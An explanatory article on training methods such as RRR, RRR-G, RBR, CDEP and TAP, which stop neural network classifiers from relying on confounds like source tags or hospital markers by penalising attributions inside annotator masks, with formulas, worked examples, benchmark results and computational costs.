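# Correcting neural networks by constraining their explanations: methods that follow "Right for the Right Reasons"

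## What problem do these methods address, and what is the RRR template?

A neural network classifier learns from inputs paired with correct answers. These pairs don't record why each answer is correct, so a network can score well by relying on something that only happens to accompany the answer in its training examples. Since 2017, researchers have developed a family of methods for correcting such networks. A person marks the part of the input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to that part. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the template for these methods, known as RRR.

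A well-known case of the fault comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for testing whether programs can recognise people, cars, horses and other things. One classifier did very well on the horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, worked out how much each pixel had contributed to its decisions, and found that for some horse pictures the pixels that counted most lay in the lower left corner, on a small tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's case for "horse". Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The collection had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed. (The Clever Hans of the title was a horse, famous around 1900, that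 could supposedly count.)

That classifier was an older kind of model, a Fisher-vector model. A neural network trained on the same photographs did rely on the horse and its rider, but it used padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square inputs, so a preprocessing step padded the edges of each photograph, and the padding for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed the problem when they checked the network's results for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when they had a computer group the results into clusters.

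The tag and the padding are both confounds. A confound is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Papers also call it a shortcut, artefact, decoy or confounder. Researchers often test these methods on the skin-lesion photographs of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) because they contain a confound that nobody planted. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) notes that coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these photographs learns to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

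### Why test accuracy hides the fault

The usual way to test a classifier is to split one collection of data at random, train on the larger part and measure accuracy on the rest. Both parts then contain the confound in the same proportion, so relying on it improves test accuracy as much as training accuracy.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The confound was the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount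 Sinai images and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network could have used this information, because another network identified the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time.

Zech and colleagues then varied the confound. When pneumonia was equally common in the training data from both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test data from those two hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on test data from the two hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. So part of the higher score came from exploiting the confound, though they could not fully separate this effect from other differences between the hospitals.

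A stricter test is worst-group accuracy, which sorts the test examples into groups by class and by whether the confound is present, then reports accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It needs a group label for each test example, which records whether the confound is present but not where it is. Even this test can fail for lack of data. The ISIC photographs, for example, include no malignant lesions with a patch beside them, which would be the most informative group.

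More careful ordinary training does not help much, because a rule based on the confound fits the data. Ross and colleagues therefore separate two properties that an accuracy score does not distinguish. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct. It is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know. Their motivating example was a model for pneumonia patients, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, which had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. This was true in the hospital records, because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care and done well there. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have endangered them.

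### Attribution maps and masks

Correcting a network in this way requires a way to see what it relies on and a way to mark where that reliance is wrong. An attribution map shows what the network relies on by scoring how much each part of an input (a pixel, a region, a word) mattered to the output. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. An image of a handwritten digit with 28 by 28 pixels has 784 such derivatives, and a large one means that a small change to that pixel would noticeably change the output.

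RRR uses input gradients rather than another attribution method available in 2017 largely because they are fast to compute. LIME, a popular tool at the time, explains a prediction by repeatedly hiding or changing parts of the input, recording how the answer changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. On a laptop, this took 1.54 seconds for one digit image, compared with 0.000045 seconds for the input gradient. LIME's speed is acceptable for explaining a single prediction but too slow for a training procedure that has to explain every example repeatedly.

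A human annotator provides the correction as a mask, usually binary, that marks which parts of an input the model should ignore or use. In RRR, a 1 means the model should ignore that part, and a 0 means the annotator has no objection to the model using it.

### The RRR loss

Training a network means adjusting its weights so as to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. The RRR loss has three terms:

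$$
L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_{i}\theta_i^{2}
$$

Here n indexes the examples, k the classes, d the values in one input, and i the network's weights θ. The true label y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the network gives each class.

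The first term is cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss. It is small when the network gives a high probability to the right class. The third is weight decay, also standard, which discourages large weights.

RRR adds the middle term, the explanation loss. For each example, it sums the log probabilities of all classes and differentiates the sum with respect to each input value. It multiplies the derivatives by the mask A to keep only those in the marked region, then squares and adds them. The loss is zero if no small change inside the mask would alter the summed log probabilities. The penalty strength λ₁, written λ from here on, sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the prediction loss. An example without a mask contributes nothing to the explanation loss, so annotators need not mark every image.

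Ross and colleagues considered rewarding gradients in the right places, but chose to penalise them in the wrong places for two reasons. First, if a network is confident in its answer and the input is far from the boundary where the answer would change, the gradient should be small even for pixels that matter. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant one should be zero.

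A simpler remedy is to delete the marked pixels, but people draw masks imprecisely, and the model can't use a pixel that was deleted by mistake. A penalty leaves the pixels in the input and only discourages the model from using them, so the prediction loss can override a bad mask. A separate mask for each example also has an advantage over a single list of banned features, because a corner of the image may be irrelevant in one photograph and contain the object in another.

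Training with this penalty takes more computation and memory. The loss contains a gradient, so minimising it requires second derivatives throughout the network. Rieger and colleagues note that even the simplest penalty of this kind more than doubles the memory needed for a given batch size.

The formula combines two older ideas. The first comes from *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992), which penalised gradients over the whole input, with no mask, so that small changes in an input would not change the output. The second comes from *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which had annotators highlight the phrases that justified their verdict on a film review and trained a linear classifier to be less confident when a phrase was removed. This raised accuracy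 from 88.5% to 92.2%.

The usual way to choose λ is to train with several values and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, a portion of the data held back for the purpose. But if the validation set shares the confound, networks that rely on it score well, so this procedure will tend to pick a λ too small to help. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the prediction loss and the explanation loss have roughly the same magnitude at the start of training, which in most of their experiments meant λ = 1000. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy, while a value far too large swamped the prediction loss and reduced accuracy to chance. The evidence for this rule of thumb is that accuracy peaked in that region on test data where the confound no longer predicted the label, and a person with a real confounded dataset usually has no such test data.

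### A worked example

A simple example is a model with two features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the logit, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then turns the logit into the probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the training example is (1, 1), the right answer is "yes", and feature 2 is the confound, so the mask is (0, 1).

A model with weights (1, 3) relies mostly on the confound, while a model with weights (4, 0) ignores it. When both features equal 1, both models have a logit of 4, so they give "yes" a probability of 0.982 and have a cross-entropy of −log 0.982 = 0.018. Their predictions are also identical on any other example where the two features are equal, so they get the same score on any test set where the confound always matches the real feature.

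The explanation loss does separate the two models. The class probabilities are p and 1 − p. As the logit changes, log p changes at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) at the rate −p, so their sum changes at the rate 1 − 2p. The logit changes by w₂ for each unit of feature 2, so the gradient inside the mask is (1 − 2p)w₂, and the penalty is its square, (1 − 2p)²w₂². With p = 0.982, (1 − 2p)² is about 0.929, so the penalty is about 0.929 × 9 = 8.36 for the first model and 0 for the second.

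| | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" at (1, 1) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| RRR penalty, before λ | 8.36 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 16 |
| Probability of "yes" at (1, −1) | 0.119 | 0.982 |

The last row shows that if the confound flips while the real feature stays the same, the first model changes its answer and the second does not. Weight decay makes the problem worse by favoring the first model, because spreading weight over two features gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one.

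The example also helps with a detail of the formula that looks arbitrary, namely the logarithms. Take the gradient of the probability p itself and the penalty becomes (p(1 − p)w₂)², which for the first model is about 0.003. A probability that is already close to 1 hardly moves, so the penalty would nearly vanish on exactly those examples where a confounded model is most confident. Ross and colleagues report that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that their gradients are more even across the region belonging to a class. (There is a price. The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so a model that always answers "fifty-fifty" incurs no penalty either, whatever it does with the confound. That fits with the guessing that sets in when λ is too large.)

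### The experiments of 2017

The main benchmark to come out of the paper is Decoy MNIST, a modified version of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each training image. Its shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the square was white for a 0 and dark grey for a 9. In the test images, the shade was random. Their small network, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, got 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images right on ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% and 55% on Decoy MNIST. When they retrained it with masks over the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

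The result has held up with a different network. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) used a convolutional network, the standard design for images. It scored 78.9% on the test images without correction and 98.8% with RRR, the same as when there were no squares at all. The confound did much less damage to this network than to the 2017 one, so papers can report different accuracies without correction on this benchmark.

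The Iris-Cancer experiment shows the same problem in tabular data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez combined two classic datasets, one of iris flowers and one of breast tumours, so that each of 100 rows held four measurements of a flower and thirty of a tumour, and the flower's species always matched the diagnosis. Averaged over 350 random splits, a network's test accuracy was 92%, and it fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test rows. A network trained with a mask over the flower measurements had nearly the same accuracy with or without them.

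The annotator alone determines which reason is right, because those 100 rows don't indicate that the flowers are the confound and the tumours the real thing. Someone who wanted to identify irises would reverse the mask, and the method would work just as well. Rieger and colleagues therefore conclude that wrong or biased explanations produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels do.

Iris-Cancer also illustrates two terms that recur in this literature. Plausibility is how well an attribution map agrees with what a person would mark, and faithfulness (some papers say fidelity) is how well it reflects what the model relies on. When Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez ran LIME on the uncorrected network, it identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. This explanation was plausible and would have reassured a doctor, but it was unfaithful. The fall from 92% to 81% shows that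 the network depended on the flower features, and the input gradients for those features were indeed large. RRR depends on faithful attributions, because reducing an attribution score changes a network's behaviour only to the extent that the score tracks that behaviour.

A third experiment used 5-by-5-pixel images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training produced networks that used the corner rule every time. When a small share of the images had masks over the corners, the network switched to the other rule. It used a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of λ values and numbers of masked images, so a penalty that is too weak or too few masks can leave a network only partly corrected.

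On the same images, a mask could also reduce the number of training examples needed. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, while ordinary training needed almost 10,000. But when only the corners were masked and there were few training examples, the network did worse than with no mask. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways and four corners can match in only four.

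These experiments show cleanly that a gradient penalty can change which rule a network learns, but their conditions were rather favorable to the method. The researchers had built each dataset themselves, knew exactly where the confound was, and could generate a perfect mask with a program.

### Finding another explanation without masks

Often the confound is unknown, so nobody can draw the mask. For these cases, "Right for the Right Reasons" (2017) offers a variant called find-another-explanation, which generates masks from the network's own gradients.

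The procedure starts by training a network normally. It then computes the input gradients over the whole training set and marks the largest, typically those at least 0.67 times the maximum, which are 2% to 5% of the total. These marks serve as the mask for a second network, which must rely on other inputs to get the answers right. The second network's marks are added to the mask for the third, and so on, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then looks through the resulting networks, each right for a different reason, and picks one.

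On the 5-by-5 images, the first two networks learned the two rules, and the third, which could use neither, did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy achieved on ordinary MNIST, although no one had marked the grey squares as irrelevant. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy, as expected of networks that no longer relied on the Iris features. However, the last networks in the Decoy MNIST series sometimes relied on the grey squares again, and on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy varied erratically from one network to the next.

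This procedure can fail even in a very simple case. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example with points on a plane, one class in the upper right quarter and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate alone separates the classes, so there are two distinct rules to find. But the first network usually learns a diagonal boundary, which uses both coordinates. Both gradients are then large, so the mask covers both coordinates, and the resulting penalty doesn't guide the second network towards either rule. Ross instead trains the networks together and penalises them for having similar gradients, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. This produced one horizontal boundary and one vertical one.

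Even when find-another-explanation works, it saves the annotator only part of the work, because someone must still judge which network is right for the right reason. Validation accuracy doesn't help with that judgement.

### The general form and the loop around it

RRR fixes several things that could be otherwise: the kind of attribution map, what the mask marks, and how to measure the mismatch between the two. Rieger and colleagues wrote the objective in a form that leaves these open:

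$$
\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, \text{expl}_X\big)
$$

The first part is the prediction loss. In the second, expl_θ(X) is the attribution map that the current network produces, expl_X is the map the person says it should produce, and L_expl measures the distance between them. RRR is the case where the map is the input gradient, the target is zero inside the mask, and the distance is a sum of squares. For the skin photographs, the target would be zero importance for the patch. Both this paper and the 2017 paper say that the argument holds if the attribution map accurately describes the network.

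The formula takes the masks as given. In practice somebody has to notice that a network is using a confound before anyone can mark it, and Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a procedure for that, explanatory interactive learning. It is a loop in which the model explains a prediction, a person corrects the explanation, and training resumes with the correction. Friedrich and colleagues divide it into four steps:

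1. Select: choose an example to show the person, at random or by some strategy.
2. Explain: have the model predict a label for it, and compute an attribution map for that prediction.
3. Obtain feedback: the person corrects the label if it is wrong, and marks the explanation if that is wrong.
4. Revise: retrain the model on the corrections, by adding an explanation loss or by adding new training examples.

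The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the limit on questions is reached. It grew out of active learning, an older technique in which a program picks the examples whose labels would be most useful and asks a person to label them. Teso and Kersting distinguish three outcomes. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, no feedback is needed. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, as in active learning. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts the model should not have used, whereas active learning would give them nothing to correct.

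In the first step, active learning normally selects examples on which the model is unsure, because it is likely to get these wrong. But a model that relies on a strong confound is confident and correct on the examples that contain it, so selecting by uncertainty may miss the images a person most needs to see.

Published experiments rarely run the whole loop with a person in it. Friedrich and colleagues note that many earlier evaluations supplied a mask for every training example from the start. Their own main comparison of six methods also uses random selection and a ready-made mask for each image.

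## What can replace the input gradient in the penalty?

The input gradient can miss a confound that the network uses, because it measures only the response to very small changes. Suppose a coloured patch of brightness x adds min(x, 1) to a network's logit, so the logit stops rising once x reaches 1. For a patch with brightness 2, the input gradient and the RRR penalty are both zero, even though removing the patch would lower the logit by 1.

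Several proposed replacements for the input gradient keep the mask and the explanation loss and change only what the loss penalises. Some aim to better describe what the network relies on, while others mainly aim to reduce the computation needed for training.

### Penalising a later layer: RRR-G

Pixel-level maps can also fail to distinguish between classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, popular pixel-level maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Their alternative, Grad-CAM, takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer instead.

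A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each place, and later layers apply further filters to these maps. By the last convolutional layer, a map may respond to something as specific as an ear or a wheel. It also still has a spatial layout, which the fully connected layers after it discard. Grad-CAM combines these maps in two steps:

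$$
\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)
$$

Here y^c is the score for class c before the network converts scores to probabilities, A^k is the k-th feature map, and Z is the number of positions in it. The first formula averages the gradient over a map to get a weight that measures how much the map matters for the class. The second multiplies each map by its weight and adds up the results. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which keeps only the positions that count in favour of the class.

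Explanations taken from the last convolutional layer have lower resolution than input gradients. VGG-16, a network common in this research, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but its last convolutional layer has only 14 by 14 positions, so each one stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Small networks have the same problem. In the network that Friedrich and colleagues used for Decoy MNIST, each position in the last convolutional layer depends on a window of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image, while the grey square measures 4 by 4. Penalizing a position whose window contains the square also discourages the network from using any part of a digit in that window.

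The ReLU also removes evidence against a class from that class's map. If a patch in a skin photograph lowers the score for "malignant", it doesn't appear in the map for "malignant", so a penalty on that map would miss it.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, brought the idea into training. They had images of small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient gel. Their network turned out to recognise the infected leaves by the gel. The method they used to correct it, now known as RRR-G, keeps the RRR formula but differentiates with respect to the values h of the final convolutional layer instead of the pixels:

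$$
\lambda \sum_n\sum_d \left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2
$$

A is again the mask, which now has to match the layer's smaller grid, and the weight c_k compensates for classes with few examples.

This formula penalises the gradients that go into Grad-CAM, but leaves out the averaging, the multiplication by the feature maps and the ReLU. When Friedrich and colleagues tested RRR-G, they instead computed the whole Grad-CAM map, rescaled it, and penalised its squared values inside the mask. Where the feature maps are zero, the Grad-CAM map is also zero, but the gradient may still be large, so results for one version may not hold for the other.

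A coarse map suited the leaf images because the whole background was irrelevant. For the small source tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs, Schramowski and colleagues returned to ordinary input gradients. RRR-G also requires a convolutional network, but the input doesn't have to be a flat image. Some of the leaf images recorded many wavelengths of light, and a network with three-dimensional filters produces a Grad-CAM map that covers wavelength as well as position.

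### Adding the effect on learning: RBR

In *Right for Better Reasons* (2021), Shao, Skryagin and colleagues objected that the input gradient treats the trained network as fixed. It shows how the answer would change if the image changed, but not how the network itself would differ if it had trained on a different image. In simple two-dimensional problems, they also found that input gradients were blurry and noisy across the whole plane, and they wanted scores that stood out near the boundary between classes. Their method, RBR, multiplies the input gradient by a second score computed with influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model depends on its data.

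The derivation starts from a fully trained model, with parameters θ̂ at which the average gradient of the loss L over the n training examples is zero. Now change the input x of one training example z by a small amount δ. The average gradient at θ̂ is no longer zero but roughly (1/n)∇ₓ∇_θL(z, θ̂)δ, where ∇ₓ∇_θL contains a mixed second derivative for each pair of input value and parameter. To get back to zero, the parameters have to move. Moving them by Δθ changes the average gradient by HΔθ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. Setting the sum of the two changes to zero gives

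$$
\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta
$$

A full influence function has one more factor, which converts the change in parameters into a change in the loss on a test example. Shao and colleagues omit this factor because they have no access to test examples during training. They also drop the constant, leaving H⁻¹∇ₓ∇_θL.

The Hessian is still a problem. It has a row and a column for every parameter, and VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters. Shao and colleagues replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring it. Their justification is that the Hessian supplies information about curvature, whereas they mainly want to know which changes to an input would change the model most. Summing the mixed derivatives over the parameters gives a score s for each input value, and the penalty multiplies it by g, the input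 gradient from RRR:

$$
s_{nd} = \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L_n}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial\theta_j}, \qquad \lambda\sum_n\sum_d \left(A_{nd}\, s_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^2
$$

Without the Hessian, the score no longer estimates where training would end up. It has a simpler meaning. Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to −∇_θL, so s measures how much a change in one input value would alter the next step. RBR therefore penalises a marked pixel only if it affects both the network's answer and what the network learns from the image. (The paper also allows mask values of −1, which should encourage the network to use a region. But the printed formula squares the mask along with everything else, so −1 and 1 have the same effect.)

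The two-feature model that illustrated RRR shows a drawback of RBR. With weights (1, 3), the model relied mostly on the confound, and its RRR penalty was 8.36. Its score s for the confound is 0.088 and its input gradient is −2.89, so its RBR penalty is only 0.065. Doubling both weights makes the model more confident but leaves its relative dependence on the confound unchanged. The RRR penalty rises to 36, while the RBR penalty falls to 0.0005, because the model has almost nothing more to learn from an example it already classifies with confidence. RBR's extra factor thus makes the penalty shrink again as confidence grows, which the logarithms in RRR prevent.

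This probably explains part of the difficulty of choosing λ for RBR. Shao and colleagues used values from 0.0001 on the leaf images to 10,000,000 on PASCAL VOC. On Decoy MNIST they used 0.001, while Friedrich and colleagues used 100,000 with a different network. Friedrich and colleagues also had to cap the explanation loss to stop the gradients from exploding, and some of their RBR training runs still produced models that did no better than guessing.

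In principle, RBR applies to any network with the necessary derivatives, convolutional or not, but its computational requirements, described below, limit how large the network can be in practice.

### Splitting the output: CDEP

Rieger and colleagues compute the explanation without gradients. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), scores a group of input values together, such as the pixels of a coloured patch. It splits every number the network computes into a part β that comes from the group and a remainder γ. Murdoch, Liu and Yu devised this decomposition in 2018 for LSTMs, a type of network that reads text word by word, and Singh, Murdoch and Yu then extended it to convolutional and other networks.

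The split begins at the input, where β holds the values in the group and γ holds all the others. Each layer passes both parts on. A layer that multiplies by weights W and adds a bias b applies W to each part separately and divides the bias between them in proportion to the sizes of Wβ and Wγ. A ReLU follows this rule:

$$
\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)
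$$

At every layer, the two parts add up to the value the network normally computes, so at the final layer they add up to the logit.

For the patch that contributed min(x, 1), β differs from the input gradient. A network can compute this function as x − ReLU(x − 1). With x = 2 and the patch as the group, the first term gives β = 2. Inside the ReLU, β is 2 − 1 = 1, so the second term subtracts 1, and the final β is 1. Removing the patch would also lower the logit by 1, whereas the input gradient was zero.

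The explanation loss compares β with the annotator's target, which is zero for a confound:

$$
\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \left\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{expl}_{x_{i,S}} \right\rVert_1
$$

Here i indexes the examples and S the groups, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. Because each β is for a group of pixels, it includes the joint effect of pixels that mean little individually. An annotator can also penalise single pixels but not groups, as Rieger and colleagues did to try to make a network rely on shape rather than colour.

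CDEP applies to any network whose layers have a rule for dividing β from γ. Rieger and colleagues used it on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs. It computes β and γ from input to output, as in an ordinary prediction, which helps most when someone trains only the last layers of an existing network. The early layers are then frozen, so the β and γ they produce never change. RRR, in contrast, has to send gradients back through the frozen layers to reach the pixels.

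Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues proposed in 2019, also deal with the levelling-off problem, by averaging gradients over many points. The method picks a random training example x′ as a reference and a random point on the straight line between x′ and the input x. It takes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference x − x′, and averages the result over many such choices. If the reference has no patch, the gradient in the example above is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, the same answer as CDEP. The method works on any differentiable network, but it still needs second derivatives in training, and more samples make it slower. Rieger and colleagues could not compare expected gradients with CDEP on the skin photographs because expected gradients were too slow and needed too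 much memory.

### Penalising activations: TAP

A network may still use a confound even when the penalty on its input gradient succeeds. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) argue that under RRR and RBR a confound can fade from the input gradients and re-emerge in deep layers. To test this, they tagged X-rays with short text that gave away the diagnosis, such as "ABC" for healthy lungs and "XYZ" for lungs with pneumonia. They trained networks with masks marking the tags, then measured what share of the tag's area the largest quarter of the input gradients covered, and did the same for the activations at each of four depths. A random quarter of positions would cover about 0.25 of the tag's area.

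The clearest case is VGG-16 on X-rays of knees, where the task was to grade arthritis on a five-point scale:

| Training | Share of tag covered by largest input gradients | Share covered by largest activations, deepest layer measured |
|---|---|---|
| Clean X-rays, no tags | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tags, no penalty | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Tags, RRR | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Tags, RBR | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Tags, TAP | 0.07 | 0.06 |

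RRR almost completely removed the tag from the input gradients, but the tag still dominated the deepest layer. The network also still used the tag, since its average error rose from 0.28 to 1.17 grades when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the tags. This is probably because the response levels off, as in the patch example. RRR flattens the network's response to small changes in the tag's pixels, but the network can still respond to a large change, such as swapping one tag for another.

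Scores from the earlier layers are much less useful for telling whether the network relies on the tag. The tag's area scored 0.99 or more in those layers even in the network trained on clean X-rays, probably because bright letters activate edge-detecting filters whether or not the network uses the filters' output to make its prediction.

Other cases support the claim less well. On the lung X-rays, VGG-16's deepest layer was about as free of the tag after RRR as after training on clean images. RRR failed on the same X-rays with DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, but the search for λ had chosen 0.0000001, and the results were almost identical to those with no penalty. That looks like a failure to find a workable penalty strength, rather than the confound re-emerging despite an effective penalty on the input gradient.

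Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the targeted activation penalty (TAP), applies the mask inside the network. It adds up the feature maps of a layer l after the ReLU to get one activation map A^l, and penalises whatever lies under a shrunken copy of the mask:

$$
\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{L}\left\lVert D(M,l)\odot A^l\right\rVert_1
$$

M is the mask, L is the number of layers, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The function D fits the mask to each layer. It first widens the marked region by one pixel in every direction, because filters spread the confound's influence beyond its edges, and then shrinks the mask to the layer's size by averaging. In deep networks, Zhang and colleagues apply the penalty at four or five spaced points instead of at every layer.

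A theorem in the TAP paper links TAP to RRR. In a network of convolutional layers with ReLUs, if training adjusts a layer's filters to fully minimise the activations at every position that depends on a given pixel, the gradient of the layer with respect to that pixel becomes zero. This is because a ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. Pushing its output down to zero puts it on the flat side, where small changes to the pixel no longer affect the output.

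In practice, however, TAP doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The prediction loss competes with the penalty, so training may not reach the penalty's minimum. The theorem also requires a penalty at every position that depends on the pixel, and deep in a network many positions do. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each position depends on a window of 196 by 196 pixels, so for a pixel near the centre of the image the penalty would have to switch off most of the layer. TAP penalises only the positions under the slightly widened mask, and positions just outside it can still carry information about the confound. The evidence that TAP still reduces input gradients is empirical. In networks trained with it, tags made up about 1% or less of the largest quarter of input gradients.

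An activation also differs from an attribution because it doesn't depend on how later layers use it. TAP therefore penalises a response to the tag even if that response doesn't affect the output, as it evidently didn't in the network trained on clean X-rays. This makes TAP less selective than RRR, though that may do little harm if the penalised region really is irrelevant.

TAP and RRR-G both depend on the spatial layout of a convolutional network, and Zhang and colleagues leave other designs to future work. They suspect that TAP is also less suited to shallow networks, where more of the parameters are in fully connected layers that TAP doesn't act on. In vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks for images, each layer can combine information from every part of the image, so a position in a late layer need not correspond to the same place in the input. RRR, RBR and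 expected gradients avoid this problem because they take their scores at the input, but they need extra computation for the derivatives.

### What the penalties cost

Ordinary training makes two passes through the network for each batch of images. The forward pass computes the output and stores every layer's activations, and the backward pass uses them to compute how each weight affects the loss. RRR first needs an extra backward pass, down to the pixels, to compute the penalty, and it has to store the intermediate results. It then has to differentiate through both the forward pass and this extra backward pass to compute how each weight affects the penalty. This takes more time and memory than ordinary training. RBR even requires third derivatives, because the score it minimises is already a second derivative.

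Zhang and colleagues measured training speed and memory use on VGG-16 with batches of 16 images. With no penalty, training ran at 12.1 iterations a second and used 4.4 gigabytes. RRR ran at 2.6 iterations a second and used 9.7 gigabytes, RBR ran at 1.7 and used 8.6, and TAP ran at 11.8 and used 4.4. TAP adds almost no time or memory because the forward pass has already computed the activations it needs. On DenseNet-121, RRR cut the speed from 11.6 iterations a second to 3.0, and RBR ran out of memory on a 10-gigabyte card.

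No experiment covers all the methods, but three sets of measurements overlap. The table gives training time as a multiple of the time without a penalty.

| Penalty | Small network, Decoy MNIST (Friedrich and colleagues) | Small network, Decoy MNIST (Rieger and colleagues) | VGG-16, X-ray-sized images (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 5.1 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| RRR-G | 3.0 | – | – |
| RBR | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
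| CDEP | 4.7 | 3.6 | – |
| Expected gradients | – | 3.8 | – |
| TAP | – | – | 1.03 |

RRR-G requires less computation than RRR. Its gradients stop at the last convolutional layer, so the second derivatives involve only the few layers after it.

CDEP's advantage over gradient penalties in speed and memory lies in training only the last layers of a large network, as Rieger and colleagues did with the skin photographs. On that task, memory limited RRR to batches of 16 images, which also prevented a wider search for good settings. Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as much faster than gradient penalties and as using much less memory, often by orders of magnitude. When they trained a whole network on Decoy MNIST, however, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data and used 0.068 gigabytes, compared with 11.2 seconds and 0.046 gigabytes for RRR. Friedrich and colleagues found CDEP slightly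 faster than RRR, but it used more graphics memory than any other method they tried.

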